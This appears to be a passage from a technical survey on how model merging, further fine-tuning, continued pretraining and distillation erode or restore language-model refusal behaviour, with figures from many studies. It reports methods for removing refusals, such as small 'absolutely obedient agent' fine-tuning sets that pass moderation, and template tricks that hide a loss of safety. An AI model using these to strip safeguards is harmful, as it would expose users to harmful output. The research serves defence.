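TIES, a method that Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, is meant to stop task vectors from interfering with each other. It first trims each vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and setting the others to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages the nonzero changes that have that sign, multiplies the average by a chosen factor, and adds the result to the starting weight.

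DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), deletes each change in a task vector with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, it deletes about nine in ten changes and makes the rest ten times as large, which keeps the expected total effect the same. Fine-tuned models often performed about as well afterward as before. DARE needs a second method to do the merging. DARE-TIES replaces the trimming step in TIES with random deletion, then chooses signs as TIES does.

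### A long task vector and a short one

Suppose a model has only three weights. Refusal training changes them by (−8, 8, 4) and grading training changes them by (2, 1, 2). These vectors are perpendicular, since −16 + 8 + 8 = 0, and have lengths 12 and 3. In the table, TIES trimming is set to keep the two largest changes in each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | −8 | 8 | 4 |
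| Grading vector | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Refusal vector, trimmed | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Grading vector, trimmed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TIES result | −8 | 8 | 2 |

The average points almost the same way as the refusal vector. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give the general rule for perpendicular vectors. If δ is the shorter length divided by the longer, then

cosine with the longer vector = 1 ÷ √(1 + δ²)

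cosine with the shorter vector = δ ÷ √(1 + δ²)

With δ = ¼, these cosines are 0.97 and 0.24. TIES makes the imbalance worse. Its merged vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the refusal vector and −0.12 with the grading vector, so it points slightly away from what the grading model learned.

The imbalance arises when TIES chooses signs, because the longer vector usually determines the result. At the first weight, for example, the refusal vector's −8 outweighs the grading vector's 2. Trimming doesn't cause the imbalance, because TIES trims each vector separately and keeps the same number of changes from both. (A single cutoff of 3 for both vectors would have deleted the grading vector entirely.) DARE doesn't correct the imbalance, because it deletes and rescales both vectors by the same rule.

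Plain averaging is more balanced than the cosines suggest, because the average contains exactly half of each vector. Grading suffers more than refusal only if half of the long refusal vector interferes with the grading answers, or if half of the short grading vector is too little to produce grading at all.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that merging task vectors of unequal length lowers accuracy substantially. Yoshida and colleagues merged eight models, one of them trained with ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. With TIES, average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.1%. When they shrank the long vector and briefly trained that model to match its original predictions before merging, accuracy recovered to 73.1%. *Task Alignment* (2026), another study of vision models, describes a simpler correction that rescales every vector to the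 length of the shortest before averaging.

### Refusal survives and grading does not

Choudhary and colleagues started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model with one billion weights. They trained one copy on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to refuse jailbreaks. They trained another on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a dataset of medical prompts with harm levels from 0 to 3. Some of the harmful prompts are disguised or framed as role-play. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for both copies. Every merge weighted the two models equally.

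| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear average kept 88% of the improvement in refusal over the starting model, but only 16% of the improvement in grading. It refused 19.0% of harmless requests, compared with 26.2% for the refusal model. Someone who tested only refusal and over-refusal might therefore miss the loss in grading and call this merge a success.

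Most of these models scored close to zero on grading, though random guessing among four equally common grades would be right about 25% of the time. They probably gave no grade for most prompts and refused or answered instead. A merged model might still detect how harmful a request is but no longer report it, much as a model can detect harm without refusing. The experiment shows that the trained grading behavior disappeared, but not that the model can no longer detect harm.

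The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they were almost perpendicular and refusal training had not simply reversed grading training. In each layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35). Where the two vectors had opposite signs, the refusal vector's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time, which fits the near-total loss of grading under TIES and DARE-TIES. SLERP matched the linear average because every layer of the fine-tuned models lay within about one degree of the starting model, close enough for the merging software to use a straight average.

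Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that each behavior depends on. Of the model's 104 heads, 76 were necessary for grading, 63 for refusal, and 46 for both. Each merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of the grading heads, but none graded well. The DARE-TIES merge refused the most jailbreaks, even though only 5 of the 17 heads necessary for refusal alone remained necessary in it. As with the refusal direction in quantized models, finding the same internal parts in a derived model is poor evidence that it behaves like its parent.

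### What the rerun with equal data shows

The refusal model was trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model, which could explain why its vector was longer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a new refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated all four merges. The new model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks.

| Merge with equal data | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
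|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

DARE-TIES reversed its earlier pattern, with the best grading of any merge and the worst refusal. Its grading result of 20.0% is still far below the grading model's 77.0%. Both of its refusal figures are almost identical to the starting model's, so it lost nearly everything that refusal training added. DARE deletes changes at random, so another attempt could turn out differently, and the paper gives only one result per merge.

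The rerun rules out unequal data as a full explanation, since grading still collapsed under the other three methods. It doesn't settle whether vector length is the cause. Choudhary and colleagues read the changed DARE-TIES result as causal support for length, but they acknowledge that the new refusal model also refused less before merging, so a shorter vector coincided with weaker refusal. They report that the share of weights with changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but not how long the new vector was. If length alone explained the linear average's result, a shorter refusal vector should have improved grading, but grading fell from 12.7% to 10.5%.

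That last result fits the other possibility, that half of the grading vector is too little. Adding half of it to the starting model, with no refusal vector, would test this directly. Choudhary and colleagues instead suggest merging the original models after making their task vectors equally long. Neither test's result is available, so unequal length remains a plausible but unproven contributor to the collapse.

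### Merging with a misaligned model

Hammoud and colleagues had earlier studied merges that include an unsafe model. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), they tested several popular methods on combinations of expert models and found that merging passed on misalignment along with expertise. Their remedy applies to methods that use data to choose how much each model contributes. They generate synthetic examples for safety and for each field of expertise, then choose the merge weights that do well on both.

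Searching over merge weights could also help when the task vectors have unequal lengths. In the three-weight example, multiplying the refusal vector by ¼ would make the two vectors equally long. A search could find that scaling, whereas Choudhary and colleagues fixed both weights at one half. However, the search protects only behaviors that its data covers. If the safety examples contained refusals but no harm grades, nothing in the search would favor weights that preserve grading.

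Merging in an unsafe model doesn't always make the result less safe. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which fulfilled 21.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test, with a coding model that fulfilled 61.3%. The merged model fulfilled 45.0% with TIES and 38.0% with task arithmetic, which simply adds scaled task vectors. With Model Stock, a variant of averaging, it fulfilled only 17.3%, fewer than either source.

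### LED-Merging as a remedy

Ma and colleagues' own method tries to keep safety and other skills in separate weights. It first scores every weight by its importance to each task, using the same kind of score that Chen and colleagues used to repair quantized models. It then selects the weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If two tasks select the same weight, neither may change it. The merged model is

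θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢ (τᵢ ⊙ mᵢ)

where the mask mᵢ marks the weights that task i may change, and λᵢ sets how strongly the task counts.

For the pair of Llama models above, LED-Merging lowered the attack success rate to 14.8%. The merged model solved 47.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the coding model. When LED-Merging combined Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model, the attack success rate was 16.0%, lower than the two source models' rates of 54.8% and 46.0%.

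The mathematics results are less encouraging. The merged Mistral model solved 50.3% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, about the same as the chat model alone (50.2%) and far below the mathematics model (75.4%). When Ma and colleagues let the tasks change the same weights, the score rose to 72.9%, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 63.0%. Preventing this overlap therefore produced most of the safety gain but removed most of the gain in mathematics. In the Llama family, the LED merge solved 49.9% of the same problems, compared with 81.1% for the chat model and 79.0% for the mathematics model.

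When a merged model is much safer than both of its sources, over-refusal could account for some of the improvement. Ma and colleagues leave out the scores of merges too broken to follow instructions, but they don't report over-refusal for their own merges.

Nobody appears to have tried LED-Merging on refusal and harm grading, and Choudhary and colleagues list it as future work. It would help in the three-weight example if the largest changes are also the most important. LED-Merging would select weight 1 for both tasks and therefore leave it unchanged, so the merged vector would be (0, 8, 2). Its cosine with the grading vector is 0.49, compared with −0.12 under TIES. The remaining refusal change would still be four times as large as the grading change, because the masks don't correct for differences in length. Grading could also lose many of the weights it needs if the two tasks overlap as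 much in their weights as they did in their attention heads.

### Evidence from larger models

No published experiment seems to repeat the merge of a refusal model and a harm-grading model at more than one billion weights. A few experiments measure other safety behaviors in larger merged models, and the results depend on which models the developer merges. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merges of task models built on safety-trained versions of Llama-2 kept a near-zero attack success rate on plainly worded harmful requests.

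Merging with a model that has no safety training can weaken a model's safety behavior. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level.

Merging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) made Llama-3 models for medicine and finance considerably safer by blending in a task vector from safety training, with little or no loss of expertise. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the safety loss that fine-tuning had caused.

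Larger models may keep more of their skills when merged. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged models specialized in safety, mathematics, coding, languages and instruction following, built on Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. The best merges of small base models recovered up to about 80% of the specialists' performance, and those of the 8B and 9B base models recovered over 90%. These figures average all five skills, so a high score could hide the loss of one of them. The training sets also differed greatly in size, with about 348,000 examples for safety and fewer than 6,000 for languages.

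## Continued pretraining and other further training on harmless data

Merging reuses changes made by earlier training, so a developer who wants a skill that no existing model has must train the assistant further, often on harmless data. Two common ways to do this are continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, and much of the evidence cited about continued pretraining comes from experiments on instruction fine-tuning.

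Continued pretraining uses raw text, such as web pages in Amharic. The model learns to predict every token x_t from the tokens before it, and nothing in the text marks a user or an assistant:

loss(raw text) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Instruction fine-tuning uses conversations. The model learns to predict only the assistant's answer a, given a system prompt s and a user's message u:

loss(instructions) = −Σ log p(a | s, u)

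The amounts of data also differ. The raw-text experiments below use hundreds of millions of tokens or more, while fine-tuning may need only a few thousand examples.

### Harmless instructions weaken refusal

This line of research began in October 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on public datasets of everyday instructions (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 (safe) to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5 before and after one pass through the training data.

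| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Ten openly harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. Ten examples that taught it to be an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the rate to 87.3%, although none contained harmful content and no moderation tool flagged them. A dataset can therefore pass moderation filters and still remove most refusals.

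Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 31.8% without them, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000, which was still four times the original rate. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

Later studies found the same effect with other data and newer models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions or general instructions weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes 2025 experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new or invented languages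 reduced safety.

The size of the loss is harder to establish, partly because fine-tuning changes how a model words its refusals. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and by different amounts in different models. A study that relies on such a search may overstate the loss.

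Results for published medical models are inconsistent. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared several of them with the models they came from. The rate of unsafe replies was 59.6 percentage points higher for UltraMedical and 35.8 points lower for Aloe-Beta, whose training data included safety examples. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical had become safer and Aloe less safe. The second study tested commands to a care robot, so the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of comparison also matters, because Aloe-Beta's improvement in the first study was measured against a base model, which had no safety training to lose.

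### Assistants trained on raw text

There is little direct evidence about continued pretraining. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024) reports the most detailed safety results. Li and Lee trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and toxicity as the percentage of replies that a classifier marked as toxic. They didn't test refusal. The last column of the table shows how far each score moved from the original chat model's value back toward the base model's.

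| Test | Base model | Assistant | After Chinese text | Return toward base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 79% |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 32% |
| Toxicity, English | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Toxicity, Chinese | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 22% |

The model lost most of its advantage in English truthfulness, but its English replies remained almost free of toxic text. Its score on a common test of general knowledge rose from 46.6 to 49.1, so that test would not have shown the loss.

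Chinese toxicity may have risen because the model started writing in a language that its safety training had barely covered, rather than because it forgot much of what that training had taught it in English. In a separate test, the original assistant answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while the retrained model answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Toxicity was also higher in versions that wrote more Chinese. One version, trained with a method that adds a small set of new weights, replied in Chinese 29% of the time and had a toxicity of 0.79. With a learning rate ten times as high, those figures were 91% and 7.97.

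Training on raw text can also damage an assistant. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* that because raw text lacks the chat template, training on it risks corrupting the abilities that depend on that template. They trained OLMo 2 assistants with 7 and 13 billion weights on 200 million tokens in each of five languages, including Nepali, Hausa and Igbo. When training could change every weight, scores for chat and instruction following fell by an average of 34.1% in the smaller model and 32.3% in the larger one.

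The remedy uses 500 examples from the assistant's original instruction data to estimate which weights matter most, then freezes half of the columns in each weight matrix before training starts. With this method, the losses shrank to 5.9% and 4.7%, and the models learned the new languages about as well as with full training. It also scored best of the methods compared on a suite of English safety tests. A developer can use it without collecting conversations in the new language, but needs some of the original instruction data or a substitute.

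An earlier experiment changed less of the model. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) added new vocabulary to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained only the parts that handle vocabulary, plus the first two and last two layers. They trained on up to 250,000 documents in each of seven languages. Scores on translated tests of truthfulness and of toxic or hateful text mostly rose, although truthfulness fell by 14 points in one case. These tests don't measure refusal either. No published study seems to compare an assistant's safety before and after training on raw text in medicine, law or finance.

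### Elasticity

One explanation for these losses is that models tend to go back to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need shorter codes. With ideal coding, a passage takes

length = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_<t)

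bits. Apart from the unit, this is the pretraining loss, so training a model amounts to finding a good code for its data. A model of limited size can't encode everything perfectly. If it has to encode several datasets at once, it does best overall by favoring the largest.

Ji and colleagues apply this to a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller new dataset D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and let ℓ be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Their theorem is

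dγ₂/dℓ = Θ(k × dγ₁/dℓ), where k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, new data harms compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as it harms compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

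The theorem assumes, among other things, that text frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The new dataset must also be much smaller than the alignment data. Fine-tuning on a few examples may satisfy that condition, but continued pretraining on a billion tokens almost certainly doesn't.

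A more basic problem is that the theorem describes one model that compresses all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. Real assistants learn from the datasets one after another, and the question is how training on the last one changes the effects of the one before it. Both γ₁ and γ₂ also rise in the theorem, so the model gets worse at pretraining text too. The theorem supports the claim that alignment is easier to lose than pretraining, but it doesn't show that a model moves back toward its base version.

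The experiments leave a similar gap. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on replies from earlier ones and earlier versions on replies from later ones. Training loss was lower when later versions trained on earlier versions' replies, in every comparison across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The two losses were also measured on different replies, so the earlier versions' replies may have been easier to predict.

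In the other main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but their safety fell faster before leveling off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a rebound toward pretraining. However, unsafe replies would push any model toward unsafe behavior, and a safer model has more safety to lose. Testing for a rebound would require harmless data that favors neither safe nor unsafe behavior.

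Ji and colleagues base their claims about scale on the same design. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). But larger models may just learn faster from a given number of examples, whatever the examples teach. Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether elasticity grows with model size to future work, although later papers cite that growth as established.

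Li and Lee's results are a partial test of elasticity, since their Chinese text was ordinary and they also measured the base model. All the scores moved toward the base model, which is consistent with elasticity. But the distance they moved ranged from 0.1% to 79%, and a ratio of dataset sizes can't explain why English truthfulness was so much more fragile than English harmlessness.

The form of the safety training also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on stock refusals and others on replies that explained the harm in each request. After further training on school mathematics, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with tailored replies. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the amount of pretraining can't explain the difference. With Mistral-7B, the tailored version ended up safer mainly because it had started safer. After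 further training on harmless instructions, its rate of harmful replies rose by 59.6 points, compared with 62.6 points for the version trained on stock refusals.

### Five fields in a row

Companies may adapt one model several times as their needs change. In *SafeAnchor* (April 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, making three passes over 5,000 examples for each field. They used instruction fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them.

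The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the TruthfulQA score, and 100 minus a score for social bias. The table compares ordinary LoRA with LoRA plus 10% safety data and with SafeAnchor, the paper's own method.

| Last field trained | Ordinary LoRA | Change | With 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 91.4 | | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
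| Law | 61.5 | −16.8 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | −17.9 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | −10.9 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | −7.8 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the loss from each field grew over the first three fields and then shrank, though finance and science each still removed about a quarter of the remaining score. A test after the first field would have shown only 13 of the 66.5 points eventually lost. The order of the first three fields hardly mattered, as the final score stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 when Guo and colleagues tried all six orders. They didn't compare this with training on 15,000 examples from a single field, so the loss may come from the total amount of training rather than from changing fields.

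SafeAnchor tries to keep new training away from the weights that matter most for safety. It starts with 500 harmful and harmless prompts that have suitable answers. For each one, it calculates the gradient h, which gives the effect of each LoRA weight on the probability of the answer, and it combines these gradients into a matrix:

F = average of hhᵀ

About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the variation in F. If the columns of V are these directions and g is the gradient from a new training example, the method replaces g with

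g′ = g − VVᵀg

This is the same kind of operation that removes a refusal direction from a model's activations, but here it removes the part of a training update that would interfere with safety. The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety and recalculates the directions after each field. It also penalizes drift in the model's predictions on the 500 prompts.

After each field, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If refusal has fallen more than 5% below its starting level, the model gets 200 steps of repair training on safety examples and data from the current field. Only three of 15 adaptations needed this repair. Most of the benefit came from changing the gradients, which alone raised the score after three fields from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty and the repair training added 2.8 points.

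After training on three fields, the model trained with SafeAnchor averaged 61.4 on medical, legal and coding tests, slightly below the 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. The whole process took about 1.3 times as long. Results were similar for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. The method slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it, since each further field still lowers the score by about two points.

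The safety score is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues don't publish its three parts. For the parent to score 91.4, its TruthfulQA score must be at least 74, even if it refuses every harmful prompt and has no measured bias. Li and Lee measured a TruthfulQA score of 44.6 for the same model, although the scoring may differ. The *SafeAnchor* appendix also uses 91.4 as the parent's refusal rate, so the published scores may not be the average that the formula describes.

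A separate test of refusal supports the ranking of the methods, though not necessarily the exact scores. After training the models on three fields, Guo and colleagues gave them 100 harmful prompts with added text designed to defeat refusals. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of them and the ordinary LoRA model 31.2%. They report no test of over-refusal. Both models have about seven billion weights. The results also provide little evidence about continued pretraining, which usually changes far more weights and uses far more text.

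### Repair with two teachers

SafeAnchor has to be in place before training begins. If a model has already lost its refusals, a developer can try to copy them back from the parent. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for this called routing-based on-policy distillation (ROPD). The student starts as a copy of the damaged model and learns from two fixed teachers. The safe parent teaches refusal, and another copy of the damaged model teaches the new skill.

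The method sends each training example to one teacher. For harmful prompts, the student learns to match the parent's probabilities for the next token, and for ordinary tasks it learns to match the damaged model's. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss at each position is

loss = Σ q(v) log[q(v) ÷ p(v)] + q̄ log(q̄ ÷ p̄)

The sum covers only the teacher's most likely tokens (50 in one experiment), and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and student assign to all other tokens. On-policy distillation normally means that the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, but the published algorithm uses stored examples, so the name is somewhat misleading.

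Guo and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately damaged by training each one on a useful task, such as writing SQL database queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on 700 harmful prompts, with the same standard chat template used throughout.

| Model | Parent | Damaged | Repaired | SQL accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
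| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% → 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% → 68.9% |

The repaired models were about as safe as their parents and kept the new skill. With a bare template, the repaired Llama model's rate was 19.7%, close to its parent's 18.6%. A simpler repair, which adds a safety task vector to the damaged weights, lowered the rates to 6.3%, 14.9% and 5.6% with nearly the same SQL accuracy. ROPD's advantage was larger when the repair and the attack used different templates.

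ROPD needs a copy of the safe parent, a set of harmful prompts and examples of the new task. In the Llama experiment, 250 harmful prompts and 1,250 task examples were enough to reach 2.4% in about 15 minutes. A larger set of 750 harmful prompts and 2,500 task examples gave 9.3%, so the outcome may vary between runs. The harmful prompts used to damage, repair and test the model all came from one dataset. Guo and colleagues don't report over-refusal.

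The method doesn't depend on how the model lost its refusals, so it could plausibly repair the milder damage from training on harmless data, but nobody seems to have tested this. Continued pretraining in a new language would pose extra problems. If the developer has added vocabulary, the parent can't assign probabilities to the new tokens. And a parent that answers Chinese prompts in English, as Llama-2-7B-Chat usually did, would be a poor teacher of refusals in Chinese.

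## Distillation from a safe teacher on harmless data

ROPD can restore refusals because its training data includes harmful prompts that a safe parent would refuse. Most distillation has another purpose, such as giving a small model some of a large model's skill. The prompts are often all harmless, so the student's training data contains no refusals of harmful requests by the teacher.

The student in distillation is often an assistant with safety training of its own, so the distilled model can inherit safety behavior from both the teacher and the original student. The student may fail to learn the teacher's refusals, or it may lose the ones it already had.

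### The distillation loss

The student usually learns from two things at once, a reference answer and the teacher's probabilities. The loss at each position in the answer is

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL divergence

The cross-entropy is −log p(y), where p(y) is the student's probability for the next token y of the reference answer. The KL divergence compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every possible next token, and α sets the weight of this comparison. Some commercial models' probabilities aren't available, but a developer can still distill these models by using their replies as the reference answers and setting α to zero.

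The KL divergence differs depending on which model comes first. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, then

forward KL = Σ q(v) log[q(v) ÷ p(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Forward KL is large when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, and reverse KL is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. A small student can't always match its teacher exactly, so the choice between the two affects which errors it makes. In the example below, the teacher splits its probability between two of three tokens. One student puts all its probability on the first token, and the other spreads it evenly over all three.

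| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Narrow student | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Even student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favors the even student and reverse KL favors the narrow one.

Neither version teaches refusal directly if no training prompt calls for it. Suppose two teachers give identical probabilities on every training prompt, but one refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the other explains it. The loss is the same for both teachers, so every update to the weights is the same and they produce the same student. How that student responds to a request for a bomb depends on its weights before distillation and on the side effects of training. (A teacher's probabilities on harmless prompts may still carry traces of its other traits, which a later section covers.)

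### Three students and one set of harmless instructions

The side effects can be large. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on three teacher-student pairs of chat models, each pair from a single family. The teachers had seven to nine billion weights and the students two or three billion. The students trained on about 11,400 examples from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions, with α = 0.5, forward KL and LoRA.

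Budathoki and colleagues used this training to make two versions of each student, one with the instructions in the model's own chat template and the other with plain text under headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". They then tested both versions with the chat template, as most users would run them. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before | Plain text | Chat template |
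|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

Every student became less safe when trained with the chat template, and the plain-text version was safer in every row. The size of the loss depended heavily on the test. The rate of fulfilling harmful requests more than tripled for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Llama on HarmBench. On AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, no distilled student fulfilled more than 6%, so a developer who relied on that test would have noticed little change.

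Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are linked to the markers in its chat template, and that training on thousands of harmless replies after those markers weakens the link. They recommend distilling on plain text, without the template, and then deploying the model with the template. They cite 2024 work by Lyu and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning.

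But the plain-text students also learned less. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.35 to 23.63 with plain text and to 30.18 with the template. Training in one format may have less effect, good or bad, on how a model behaves in another. Budathoki and colleagues reject the idea that the plain-text students are safer only because they follow instructions less well, but their counterexample depends on a single HarmBench result for Llama that may be unreliable, for reasons given below.

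Tests without the chat template support the idea that the damage is greatest in the format used for training. In these tests, the plain-text students' ASR on SORRY-Bench was higher than before distillation by 15.5 points for Llama, 21.1 for Gemma and 12.7 for Qwen. Plain-text distillation had therefore damaged these students too, but mostly in a format that the standard test doesn't use. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use that format by leaving out the template.

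Mixing the two formats is a compromise. When half of Gemma's examples used the template, the model achieved 93% of the full gain in overlap with reference answers, and its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 38.94%, about two-thirds of the full increase.

### The student's template and the teacher's

The student and teacher can see the same prompt in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues tried all four combinations of formats for Llama and Gemma and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the loss of safety behavior, but their results don't support this very well.

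| Who used the chat template | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.72% | 12.18% | 16.04% | 11.56% |
| Neither | 27.36% | 29.81% | 19.18% | 14.25% |
| Teacher only | 26.36% | 11.44% | 16.90% | 12.50% |
| Student only | 28.33% | 13.44% | 18.33% | 12.75% |
| Both | 30.86% | 39.75% | 51.36% | 19.56% |

When only the student used the template, ASR rose by just 1.2 to 2.3 points. For Gemma, the rise was smaller than when neither model used it. With one exception, large rises occurred only when both models used the template. Budathoki and colleagues also write that matched templates are the main source of the loss of safety, and this explanation fits the results better.

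The exception is Llama's 29.81% on HarmBench when neither model used the template. This result may not be stable, because the same setup with reverse KL gave 12.56%, almost the same as before distillation. The extra harm from the chat template was more consistent. With reverse KL, the template still produced higher rates than plain text for all three students on both tests.

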